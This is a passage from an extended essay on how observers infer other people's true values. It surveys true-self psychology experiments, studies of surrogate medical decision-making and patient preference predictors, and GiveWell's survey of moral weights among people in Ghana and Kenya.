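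The stakes in Cologne were small, and it is unclear how far the results apply to larger decisions. A student who removes a €4 option may think harder before overruling Mr R., or may feel more entitled to do so because so much depends on it. The food boxes mattered more, since the average SNAP benefit was between about $200 and $260 a month. But money and groceries are unusually easy to compare, and an experimenter can express a disagreement about them in dollars, while the intern and Mr R. have no such scale for comparing life on a ventilator with death.

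The architects also never met or questioned the people whose options they removed. Doctors and relatives can ask, although they often have their own interests in the answer. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels hoped that researchers would test doctors and policymakers, whom they call "professional paternalists". Such people know more than students do about the choices they restrict. But Grossmann's architects knew both the odds and what the chooser would have wanted, and many still imposed something else.

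## Experiments on how observers decide what someone truly values

An architect who imposes a food box on a man who wants gift cards is overruling him, but she can claim to be carrying out his wishes if she says that deep down he *really* wants the food. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against this reasoning in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958).

Berlin began with the ordinary idea that a free person is her own master. Someone who struggles with a craving or panic may come to think of herself as having a higher part that ought to rule a lower part. Other people can then claim to know the higher part better than she does, and ignore or even bully her on behalf of her "real" self. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified, but he objected to the claim that their real selves have agreed to it and so it isn't coercion at all. He called it a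 "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if she were different with what she actually chooses.

Berlin's warning applies to any internal standard that includes values the chooser doesn't now express. A doctor who follows society's standards and transfuses a Jehovah's Witness at least knows he is going against the patient's wishes. An observer who appeals to the patient's real self thinks she is on the patient's side, and she may be right. Berlin gave a reason to distrust her, but he had no evidence about how people decide what someone else's real self wants.

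### Changes for better and for worse

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers are more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad. Participants read stories about strangers who had changed. In one story, some participants read about a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, and others read about the reverse change. All participants then said whether the change came from his "true self" (the deepest and most essential part of him), his "surface self" (what he had learned from society or other people), or neither.

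This result alone doesn't show that observers rely on their own values, because people who behave badly may often have private doubts about it, and a sensible observer would take that into account. A second study therefore used changes that liberals and conservatives view differently, such as an atheist becoming religious or someone who denied global warming coming to support the environment. Participants tended to see a change as the person's true self emerging when it fitted their own politics.

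The third study, which Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) describe in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, is closest to the problem of an internal standard. Some participants read about a man who strongly desired other men but believed, on reflection, that homosexuality was wrong. Others read about a man who felt a strong distaste for gay people but believed, on reflection, that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. Everyone then judged whether the man's belief was part of his true self.

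Someone who thinks a person's considered beliefs show who they are should say yes in both cases, and someone who trusts feelings over beliefs should say no in both. Instead, liberals tended to count the accepting belief as part of who the person is but not the condemning one, while conservatives did the opposite. So two observers could both sincerely try to judge the first man by his own values, and one would tell him to find a boyfriend while the other would tell him to resist temptation.

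Knobe has discussed a real man in this position, the "ex-gay" devotee Mark Pierpont. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Knobe's view that judgments about Pierpont's true self depend on "what sorts of lives are really worth living". It also quotes a reply by the writer Noah Millman. Millman would bet that Pierpont sees the "real" Pierpont as the one in conflict, since both the desire and the repression come from him.

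Some participants seem to have thought about the conflict in Millman's way. In *The True Self*, a review of this research, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman report that many people who read about the man with the accepting belief placed both his belief and his distaste in his true self. An observer who accepts that both sides of a conflict can belong to the true self doesn't have to decide which one shows what the person truly values.

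### The 2025 replication

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans recruited online. Reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. The table compares effect sizes using partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers associated with the factor under study, once other measured factors are set aside. Psychologists conventionally call 0.14 a large effect.

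| Effect on true-self judgments | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the change is good, bad or neutral (choice of true self, surface self or neither) | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Whether the change is good, bad or neutral (nine-point rating) | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Whether the change fits the observer's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The effects of good and bad changes shrank but were still large. Lee and Feldman had suspected that the original figures, from only 130 people, were too high. The political effect grew much larger, which is harder to explain. Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale and slightly altered the stories, and American politics may also have become more divided between the two studies.

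Participants credited the true self with about 68 per cent of the good changes, 54 per cent of the bad ones and 37 per cent of neutral changes, such as coming to prefer dogs to cats. So they often attributed bad behaviour to the true self, though less often than good behaviour.

Two of the eight moral stories did not show the expected pattern when participants had to choose between the true self and the surface self. For a romantic partner, it made no clear difference whether the change was for the better or the worse. The result was reversed for a boss, with 59 per cent of participants crediting the true self when the boss changed for the worse and 44 per cent when the boss changed for the better. Perhaps people suspect that a boss who becomes nicer has an ulterior motive. But on the nine-point rating, Lee and Feldman found the expected difference in all eight stories, though it was small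 for the boss.

The political result held on average across the stories. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to make the change.

| Observers | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

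Liberals and conservatives disagreed much more about the conservative changes than about the liberal ones. The choice of stories may be partly responsible, since many conservatives would also approve of liberal changes such as a greedy person becoming generous or a vandal leaving abortion clinics alone.

Lee and Feldman also found that people were slightly more likely to think a change reflected someone's true self if they thought it fitted social norms. The correlations were weak, mostly between 0.07 and 0.30, and they don't show which judgment influenced the other. But they are a reason for care when judging someone who breaks with custom, because observers may think she is being less herself when she does.

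Lee and Feldman left the story of the man torn between desire and belief out of their replication because it involved religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing topic in the United States. The evidence that observers' own politics affect which side of an inner conflict they think reflects a person's true values is therefore less secure than the evidence about people who change.

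### Judging whether someone is happy, weak-willed or committed to a value

Observers rarely talk about someone's true self and are more likely to say that she isn't really happy, or that she gave in to weakness. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe found that these judgments also depend on what the observer thinks is right, even though they sound like descriptions of her state of mind.

In one experiment, 54 students read about a man called Jim. In one version, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels pulled towards discrimination and acts on the feeling. In the other, he believes he should favour his own race but sometimes feels pulled towards treating people equally and acts on that. In both versions, he wishes the pull would go away. Tiberius and many other philosophers think that a person must endorse something to value it. On that view, Jim does not value what he is pulled towards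 in either version.

The students were more inclined to agree that the second Jim actually valued equality than that the first actually valued discrimination. The average ratings were 4.41 and 6.63, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). Their answers about what Jim's feelings and beliefs were drawing him to do didn't differ noticeably. They seem to have accepted the same facts about his mind, but more readily counted what drew him as one of his values when they approved of it.

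In another experiment, 161 adults judged characters who felt good almost every day and were highly satisfied with their lives. In one version, a woman called Maria is devoted to her children, while in the other she chases celebrities, drinks, and neglects old friends unless they know someone famous. Other pairs included a nurse who helps patients and a nurse who poisons them. Participants rated the good characters' happiness at 6.25 out of 7 and the bad characters' at 5.21. They were also more inclined to think that the bad characters felt differently about their lives deep down.

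A rating of 5.21 still means that most participants thought the bad characters were fairly happy. But the difference is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid value judgments by measuring subjective welfare. An observer applying Sumner's test of satisfaction may decide that a person's satisfaction is shallow because he disapproves of how she lives, yet believe that he has only observed a fact about her.

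Judgments of weak will varied much more. In one version of a story, John, a professional assassin, decides to quit, but the next day the money tempts him and he kills someone. In the other version, he decides to carry on killing, but the next day he gives in to the feeling that it is wrong and looks for peaceful work. In both versions, he acts against his own decision while still thinking it best. The study had 139 adults read this story or a similar one about a robber. Their agreement that the character showed weakness of will averaged 5.73 out of 9 when he gave in to the bad impulse and 2.74 when he gave in to the good one.

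This matters for nudges meant to correct lapses of self-control. A choice architect who notices lapses only when she disapproves of the result will correct people by her own standards. She would call it weakness if Jane resolved to eat fruit and took the cake, but perhaps not if Jane resolved to enjoy a cake and lost her nerve.

To test whether beliefs about the true self cause these judgments, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe told 570 people that John was either good or evil deep down. Participants who were told he was evil rated him about half a standard deviation happier in a bad life. They were also more inclined to say that he valued discrimination, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation. However, this group also read that John never felt remorse and went on to pursue evil in every way he could. These facts about his attitudes, rather than beliefs about his true self, could explain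 some of the effect.

### Other cultures and people who dislike people

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether the pattern was limited to Americans. They gave the stories about good and bad changes to people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia, and analysed answers from 551 participants. Participants also completed twenty sentences beginning with "I am". The Americans described themselves less in terms of their relationships than the other groups did, as the researchers had expected from earlier studies.

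In all four countries, people attributed good changes to the true self more than bad ones, and the size of the difference did not vary significantly between countries. The number of good changes they attributed to the true self did vary, averaging 2.51 out of four for Americans, 2.15 for Russians, 1.77 for Singaporeans and 1.68 for Colombians. The participants outside the United States came from public universities and were in their early or mid-twenties on average, so the study can't establish that the pattern is universal.

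The stories also described changes that nearly everyone would judge the same way. Strohminger and colleagues predict that people from cultures with different ideas of what is good will also disagree about what belongs to a person's true self. If they are right, a habit of mind that people share everywhere could make them worse at understanding one another. A foreign aid worker and a village elder might reason in the same way about a young woman torn over an arranged marriage, and reach opposite conclusions about what she really wants.

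De Freitas and colleagues also studied Americans with a low opinion of humanity. These misanthropes were more likely than other participants to predict that a reformed character would go back to his bad ways, but no less likely to say that the reform reflected his true self. When rating how true changes were to the self, the most misanthropic participants, about forty people, gave good changes 5.92 out of 9 and bad changes 4.10.

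### A belief that people are good deep down

Newman, Knobe and their co-authors explain these findings by a general belief that everyone has a morally good true self. Strohminger and colleagues suggest that this belief may come from a wider habit of thinking that things have hidden essences. People also tend to think that nations, rock bands, universities and academic conferences keep more of their identity when they improve than when they get worse. An emotional need to think well of these things seems unlikely to explain this, especially for conferences.

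Other scholars have suggested that people are flattering themselves. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, Strohminger replies that this can't be the main explanation, because people judge strangers the same way.

Lee and Feldman asked participants directly how good or bad they believed the true self to be. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the average person's true self at 72 for being good and 27 for being bad. Those who rated it higher for goodness were also more likely to think that good changes reflected the true self, but the correlation was at most 0.28. Belief in a good true self therefore explains little of the variation between observers, though it could still influence them all about equally.

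If this explanation is right, even an observer who sincerely tries to find the chooser's deepest values finds what he himself thinks good, and he can dismiss contrary evidence as superficial. Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though possibly a useful one, because what people include in it depends on their own values and no evidence can disprove it.

That conclusion goes further than the experiments support. They show that observers are unreliable judges of other people's deepest values, but people may still have such values. An observer can still check the long-held values that Ben-Moshe relies on against what the person has said and done. Where that evidence is missing, the experiments are a good reason for the observer not to rely on his own sense of who the person is deep down.

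### A reasonable guess about a stranger

Participants may instead have relied on what people are generally like because the stories told them so little about the person. The stories were a few sentences long, and some of Lee and Feldman's participants complained that they couldn't judge a person's true self without knowing more, such as the motives for the change. About 65 per cent of participants attributed the change to the person's true self when someone overcame alcoholism, compared with 35 per cent when someone developed it. That difference is reasonable if most people who drink too much wish they didn't.

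If this explanation is right, an observer should make fewer mistakes as he learns more about the chooser. A daughter who has known her father for fifty years would need to guess much less than a doctor who met him yesterday. The observer would have a duty to keep asking questions and to give up his first impression when the answers contradict it.

But guesswork about what people are generally like doesn't easily explain why liberals and conservatives drew different conclusions from the same story, since the two groups can't both be right. Each group may mostly know people who share its views, in which case its guess is sincere but also a form of the false consensus effect. Guesswork also has trouble explaining the misanthropes, whose low expectations of how people would behave did not lower their opinion of people's true selves. Researchers could test the explanation by giving observers more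 and more evidence about the man torn between desire and belief, and seeing whether liberals and conservatives came to agree.

### Charity towards a divided mind

The story about Jim comes from earlier work by Knobe and the philosopher Erica Roedder. They concluded that morality is part of the ordinary concept of valuing, so people who say someone values a thing are partly saying that the thing is good. Kauppinen (2006), in *Lovers of the Good*, replies that the concept is purely psychological and that observers' morals affect only how they fill the gaps in the story.

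The man in the story has conflicting beliefs, feelings and wishes. To make sense of him, a reader has to imagine which of these fit with the rest of his mind, and the principle of charity leads her to favour the ones she would share. Kauppinen compares the man who is drawn towards equality to Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Huck was taught this belief, whereas his wish to protect his friend fits what he has seen and felt. A reader who imagines the man this way has a psychological reason for saying that he values equality.

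This kind of charity has limits. Kauppinen says that nobody hesitates to attribute terrible values to Hitler, because all the evidence points that way. He also argues that charity usually leads to the truth, because a person chosen at random is much more likely than not to know that it's wrong to kick a man on the ground and good to keep a promise. So an observer will be right more often if she assumes that people hold such values until she learns otherwise.

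Suppose two observers with different morals disagree about what a man values. If Knobe and Roedder are right, the observers could disagree even if they knew everything about his thoughts and feelings, and neither need be wrong about his psychology. They would then do better to avoid the word "values" and ask narrower questions, such as what he feels guilty about and which of his wishes he would give up if he could. If Kauppinen is right, at least one of them has wrongly filled a gap in what they know about him, and more evidence could reveal the mistake.

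Kauppinen's argument from the odds is convincing for promises and cruelty, where nearly everybody agrees, but it is of little use for the man who desires other men and thinks it wrong. A liberal will assume that he must know, at some level, that nothing is wrong with his desire, and a conservative will assume that he must know something is. Both are being charitable by their own standards. But charity requires only that an observer make sense of both his desire and his belief. Either observer can do that, so charity gives neither of them a reason to discount the desire or the belief.

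An observer can check herself by imagining the same conflict with the sides reversed. The intern could imagine that Mr R. had always said he would rather die than live on a ventilator, but now asked to be kept alive. If she would accept that request without looking for his deeper values, she is relying partly on her own view that life is worth having.

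## Surveys that compare outsiders' assumptions with people's own answers

An intern who reverses the details of a case in her head may notice that she is relying on her own view of life, but she won't learn how much it differs from the patient's. To find out, someone has to ask them both the same question separately and compare the answers. Researchers have done this with relatives who make medical decisions for patients, and with an organisation that decides which foreign aid programmes for very poor people deserve money.

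### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

When a patient can't decide for herself and has left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, most often her spouse or another close relative. The surrogate's job is to choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate would want something else in her place. Doctors and lawyers call this internal standard *substituted judgment*.

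An unconscious patient can't say whether her surrogate chose what she would have wanted, so researchers ask conscious patients and their surrogates about imaginary cases. In one case, the patient imagines that she has had a major stroke, is in a coma and can't breathe without a machine. After a few months, her doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake. The patient says whether she would want the doctor to try to revive her if her heart stopped, and her surrogate separately predicts her answer.

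In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either.

Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 Swiss people aged fifty or over whose partners had answered the same questions. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment at the end of life "rather" or "very" well. But 27 per cent were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation, and 42 per cent were wrong about whether choosing where to die was important to their partner. More confident people were only slightly more accurate. Out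 of three questions about treatment, the most confident people got about half a question more right than the least confident.

Many of the errors come from projection. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, asked 60 students to predict a parent's wishes and the chosen surrogates of 361 older outpatients to predict the patients' wishes. The surrogates also said what they would want for themselves, and their predictions were closer to their own wishes than to those of the person they were predicting for. Most of the wrong predictions came from surrogates who assumed the other person wanted what they did. Even so, surrogates who predicted their own choice were right more often than those who predicted the opposite.

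Some simple arithmetic explains why. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, cite a national survey in which 75 per cent of American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose the other 25 per cent would want it. A surrogate who gives her own answer on behalf of a complete stranger will be right whenever the two of them happen to agree, which has a probability of

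0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

So she will be right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by tossing a coin. She would probably do better with a relative, since relatives tend to have more in common than strangers. But she could be right 75 per cent of the time, even with strangers, by ignoring her own wishes and predicting what most people want. Projection works worst for surrogates with unusual values. A surrogate who would want to be kept alive, and assumes that a stranger would too, will be wrong three times out of four. The false consensus effect also makes her unlikely to realise how unusual she is.

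The Swiss couples could have used the same shortcut. Nearly 95 per cent of them would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they had no real hope of recovering their mental capacity. Only 81 per cent correctly predicted their partner's answer, partly because some said they had no idea. A stranger who predicted "forgo" every time would have been right more often than the partners were.

### Predicting a patient's wishes from other people's

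If the majority's answer is a better guide than the surrogate's own, doctors could consult the majority. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a computer program that would use the wishes of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. They imagine a seventy-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90 per cent of similar men would refuse antibiotics in that condition, his doctors have strong evidence that he would refuse them too. The doctors would consult the program only if they had no evidence of his own wishes.

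The data for such a program didn't exist, so Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude version with a single rule that took no account of who the patient was. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would not want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68 per cent.

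The rule would wrongly predict the wishes of a man like Mr R., who can reason, remember and communicate but has asked to die. His doctors can ask him instead of relying on a prediction, but another man with the same injuries and wishes might be unconscious. A program with more data could take paralysis and religion into account. Without data on religion, it would predict that a Jehovah's Witness wants a blood transfusion.

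Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted large surveys that would record people's backgrounds, attitudes and experiences along with the treatments they would want. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient if it came from facts about her group rather than her own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* responds by proposing to train a language model on material by or about the individual patient. It opens with the case of S, a married woman of twenty-six who is in a vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no written instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. They may all be trying to judge by her values already, so reminding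 them to do so won't settle the dispute.

The first predictor to use machine learning appeared in September 2025, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. The paper used answers from 1,811 people in the Swiss part of the survey that Meier and colleagues had drawn on. One model used only demographic facts about each person, another used what a hospital record would probably contain, and a third used more information about the person's own preferences. All three were better than people's partners at predicting who wanted resuscitation, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time. That is a modest success, because always predicting "yes" would have been right about 63 per cent of the time, the share of Meier and colleagues' sample who wanted resuscitation.

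Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that two of this model's developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised hopes for a personalised predictor as too optimistic. Earp and colleagues had not finished testing their own prototype by April 2026. They are encouraged by a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes and values with about 85 per cent accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. But general attitudes may be easier to predict than a decision about dying.

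### Patients without a settled wish, and patients who want their family to decide

A program can predict a patient's wishes correctly only if the patient has wishes to predict. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports, from a review of earlier research, that about 30 per cent of patients change their minds unpredictably about end-of-life care. Some may have had one firm wish and later another. Others may, like Mary with her two health plans, have had no view until somebody asked. For them, a program can estimate only what they would probably have said if a researcher had asked on a particular day.

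Testing doesn't remove this difficulty. As Earp and colleagues explain, a patient who dies can't say whether the decision was right, and one who recovers may have changed so much that she answers differently than she would have before. Researchers therefore have to compare surrogates and programs on imaginary cases, in which people say what they expect to want.

Observers can also see a conflict in a patient's wishes where there may be none. Meier and colleagues call it inconsistent that some people reject life-prolonging treatment but want resuscitation. However, the resuscitation question was about people in their present state of health, while the treatment question was about people unlikely to regain their capacity. Someone could sensibly want doctors to restart her heart today but let her die after a devastating stroke.

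Many patients also care about who decides. In *Surrogate Decision Making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) asked 618 people online and 50 older people, mostly in Switzerland, to imagine being either an incapacitated patient or a patient's relative. Participants then ranked six ways of reaching a decision. Both groups most wanted a surrogate the patient had chosen, followed by a family discussion and then a family vote. A statistical rule that followed the majority of similar patients was among the least popular. In a second study, with 64 families, the various ways of letting relatives decide were about equally accurate.

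Suppose a woman would rather have her daughter make a slightly worse decision about her treatment than have a computer make a better one. A doctor who overrides the daughter to honour the woman's wishes about treatment ignores her wish to have her daughter decide. Judging by the woman's own values therefore requires considering who she wants to decide as well as which treatment she would want.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had already made decisions as surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme in the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not use a predictor because they had decided by what was best for the patient instead of what the patient would have chosen, so they had evidently not followed the rule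 of substituted judgment. The paper also notes that patients strongly support predictors. This need not contradict Frey and colleagues, since a person may welcome a forecast without wanting it to settle the decision.

### What people in extreme poverty said about saving lives

GiveWell, an American non-profit, recommends charities according to how much good they do per dollar. It directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024. To compare a programme that saves children from malaria with one that gives out cash, it uses *moral weights*, numbers for how valuable each outcome is. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1. Until 2019, GiveWell asked its staff for their own weights and relied on the median. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) lists some of what staff took into account, including life expectancy, grief, economic contributions, and how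 far a child has developed as a person. Staff valued preventing the death of a child under five at 47 and preventing an older person's death at 85.

These were outsiders' values, so GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to find out how people in the communities it served would answer. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey of 1,820 people in four regions of Ghana and Kenya. They consumed on average about $329 worth of goods a year, and fewer than half could read and write.

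Interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut this to 15. They asked each person how much she would pay for the medicine, in small instalments if she liked, for herself and for one of her children. The average for a child under five was about $204. Giving the medicine to 200 children would prevent one death on average (200 × 5/1,000 = 1), and 200 payments of $204 total about $40,800. IDinsight estimated that doubling a poor person's consumption for a year would cost $286. Dividing $40,800 by $286 gives a moral weight of about 143.

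Interviewers also asked people to choose between programmes for their community. One programme might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while another saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. Interviewers then raised the number of families to see when people would switch. About 54 per cent switched at some point, and 8 per cent always preferred the cash. The remaining 38 per cent always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative was $10 million. In a third set of questions, people chose between saving, say, 300 children under five and 500 adults aged 19 to 40.

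| Source of the weights | Preventing the death of a child under five | Preventing the death of an older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Payments for medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |

GiveWell's staff had ranked adults above young children, but the people surveyed ranked young children higher. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* averages the results of two methods and finds that respondents valued preventing a young child's death 4.9 times as highly as the staff did, and an older person's 1.7 times as highly. GiveWell had thought that people might prefer to save adults because adults care for others and earn money. Many respondents instead argued that a child still has the potential to achieve things, or that no amount of money could justify giving up the chance to save a life.

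IDinsight's *Ethical reasoning of survey respondents in Ghana and Kenya* reports some of these arguments at length, under invented names. Attah, a farmer in Ghana with six children, would save a sick child before helping the rest of the child's family with money, because a child can't go to anyone for support. If the sick person were an adult, he would choose the money. Ali, a guard in Kenya, would spend everything on cash and nothing on mosquito nets. He thinks many deaths result from people's own choices, and that "poverty is a disease that is worse than malaria". Patience, who lives in the same Ghanaian district as Attah, expects cash to go on alcohol and food. The Americans who imposed food boxes on aid recipients would have agreed with her, but she doesn't trust herself with cash either and would rather have fertiliser, which she can use only on the farm.

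### How the weights can change the best charity

Three hypothetical charities have the same budget. One would prevent the deaths of 10 children under five, another the deaths of 8 older people, and the third would double a year's consumption for 700 people. GiveWell's method scores a charity by multiplying each result by its weight. With the staff's weights, the charity for children scores 10 × 47 = 470.

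| Charity | Staff weights | Payments for medicine | Choices between programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 10 deaths of young children | 470 | 1,430 | 3,180 |
| Prevents 8 deaths of older people | 680 | 944 | 1,336 |
| Doubles consumption for 700 people | 700 | 700 | 700 |

The charities do the same things in every column, but the cash charity ranks first under the staff's values and last under those of the people surveyed.

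With real charities, the weights have mattered less than this. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* estimates very roughly that $10,000 can either double a year's consumption for around 15 people or save two children from malaria. Even with the staff's old weight of 47 for each life saved, the malaria programme would score 94 against 15 for the cash, although the cash score leaves out some indirect benefits. The weights matter more for programmes near the minimum score GiveWell requires for a recommendation. GiveWell (2025) says that doubling the value it places on consumption would bring some income-raising programmes above that minimum, and that it would then expect to fund fewer life-saving ones.

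### What GiveWell did with the answers

In November 2019, GiveWell set both of its weights for preventing a death at 100, closer than before to the respondents' answers but still well short of them. GiveWell attributed the change partly to the survey and partly to other arguments for valuing health more, and said the change had no major effect on that year's recommended funding. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* gives the survey more credit, saying the results led GiveWell to direct more money to health charities, especially those that save young children. The two accounts may cover different periods.

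A year later, GiveWell (2020) wrote that it did not believe the results were "a true, credible set of preferences". It also needed weights for more exact ages, including newborns, which the survey could not supply. It therefore asked roughly 70 of its largest donors whom they would save, and gave their answers 60 per cent of the weight, one staff member's earlier weights 10 per cent, and years of life lost 30 per cent. Years of life lost is a standard health measure based on how long people of each age can expect to live. GiveWell used it in place of the survey, whose results were broadly similar but too jagged to use directly. The survey still had some influence on the ratio between saving lives and raising consumption, which GiveWell left unchanged.

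The villagers surveyed knew the most about life in poor villages, but GiveWell based its new age weights most heavily on the answers of donors, nearly all of them men, who by its own account knew little about that life. It had practical reasons, since the donors had answered questions about newborns and stillbirths, and GiveWell wanted them to know what they were paying for. But its main stated reason was that the donors' answers formed "the most plausible set of weights", and plausibility depends on who is judging. The donors did agree with the villagers that young children should count for more than they had under the staff's median.

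GiveWell now assigns a value of 134 to saving a five-year-old, 86 to saving a forty-year-old and 84 to saving a newborn. It says it is not satisfied with these numbers, which came from a series of separate projects and practical adjustments rather than a clear rationale.

In January 2025, GiveWell gave IDinsight $299,083 to review recent research and try out better questions. According to *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, GiveWell put the chance of funding another full survey at 70 per cent. But it saw only a 15 per cent chance that such a survey would change the ratio between the value of a young child's life and that of a year of doubled consumption by more than half.

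In IDinsight's pilots in Kenya and India, interviewers asked people to explain the questions back to them, gave them time to think, and read out a script meant to stop them treating the choices as unreal. They also tried rewarding people for honest answers and asking them to guess what others would say. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyans still said that no number of cash payments could outweigh one more child's life. When the choice was between cash and access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone refused to name an amount of cash that would change their mind. IDinsight recommended returning to the 2019 questions about payments for medicine, and says that GiveWell is preparing to collect more data.

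### When an answer surprises the observer

GiveWell had good reasons to be cautious about the survey. Only 34 per cent of respondents knew at the first attempt that a risk of 1 in 100 is greater than a risk of 2 in 1,000. In an early pilot, people would pay only twice as much for a vaccine that worked thirty times as well, so a different question could have produced a much lower value of life. GiveWell also noticed that people seemed to value children of seven and eight far more than children of six or nine, which looks like a chance result of small samples. A researcher could raise these doubts about method whatever her own values were, and GiveWell raised some of them about such surveys in general, including those in rich countries.

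GiveWell also worried that the answers might rest on opinions with which it fundamentally disagreed. It called the refusal to trade a life for $10 million "an extraordinary result without extraordinary evidence", though it granted that this might be a true preference. But many people in rich countries also say that no sum of money is worth a child's life, and observers don't usually conclude that they misunderstood the question.

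The results depend heavily on how an analyst treats these refusals. In Ghana, where 52 per cent of people always chose to save the child, the choices between programmes imply that a young child's life is worth about $200,900. In Kenya, where 24 per cent did, the figure is about $14,500. Dividing these values by $286 gives moral weights of about 702 and 51. The Kenyan weight is almost the same as the GiveWell staff's. Both estimates are extremely imprecise, so an analyst who wanted to confirm or overturn the staff's values could find respectable grounds for doing so.

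One safeguard is to decide which answers to exclude before seeing any of them. For the medicine questions, IDinsight announced in advance that it would use only the answers of people who could compare simple risks, and about 62 per cent of respondents passed that test. Another safeguard is to improve the method and see whether the surprising answer goes away. The improved method in the 2025 pilots didn't reduce the refusals, which counts against confusion as their cause. People may still have given the answer they thought would look decent, since they may have wanted to look decent in both years.

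GiveWell also compared what people said with what they did. People in poor countries often spend little on preventive medicine, which suggests that they value health less than the survey implies. But GiveWell acknowledges that they may not know how well the medicine works. They may also be short of cash, and a woman can spend her last dollar on food and still want a donor to put saving children first. Their spending therefore can't show how much they value health without an assumption about which explanation is right, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

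Even if GiveWell had deferred to the survey, it would not have been judging purely by the values of the people affected, because nobody interviewed the children under five. When Attah chooses to save a child, he is an observer judging what is good for someone else by his own values, and so is Ali when he chooses cash for his neighbours. They know far more than a donor in San Francisco about what malaria and poverty are like, which is a good reason to listen to them, but their ranking of a child's life against an adult's is still their own and not the child's.

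An observer needs her own values even to check the method. Redfern and colleagues found that, if a young child's life counts as 1, the choices between programmes imply a value of −0.71 for a person over forty. Taken literally, this means the respondents would rather a programme let such people die. GiveWell took this as a sign that the method may be unreliable, but one reason for rejecting the result is that almost everyone thinks the life of a forty-five-year-old is worth something. Davidson's interpreter does the same when he decides that he has misheard a stranger because he can't otherwise make sense of her. But an observer can understand someone who refuses to put a price on a child's life, so if she discounts that answer merely because she disagrees, she has gone back to her own values.

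Surrogates will face the same temptation if hospitals adopt programs that predict what patients would choose. A daughter who learns that 90 per cent of people like her mother would refuse the ventilator can object that her mother was never like other people. She may be right, since she knows things about her mother that no program has data on. But she should also ask herself whether she would have objected if the program had predicted what she hoped.

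## Case studies and fieldwork: disability, unequal customs and religious practice

An observer can check whether he has misjudged someone by asking her and comparing her answer with his guess, as GiveWell did through IDinsight. This helps only if her answer is a good guide to her welfare, and people who have always had little may have learned to be content with it. If hardship or custom formed a woman's values, an observer who judges her life by them may simply be approving of the hardship, but if he sets them aside, he is again judging her by his own values.

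### The fox and the grapes

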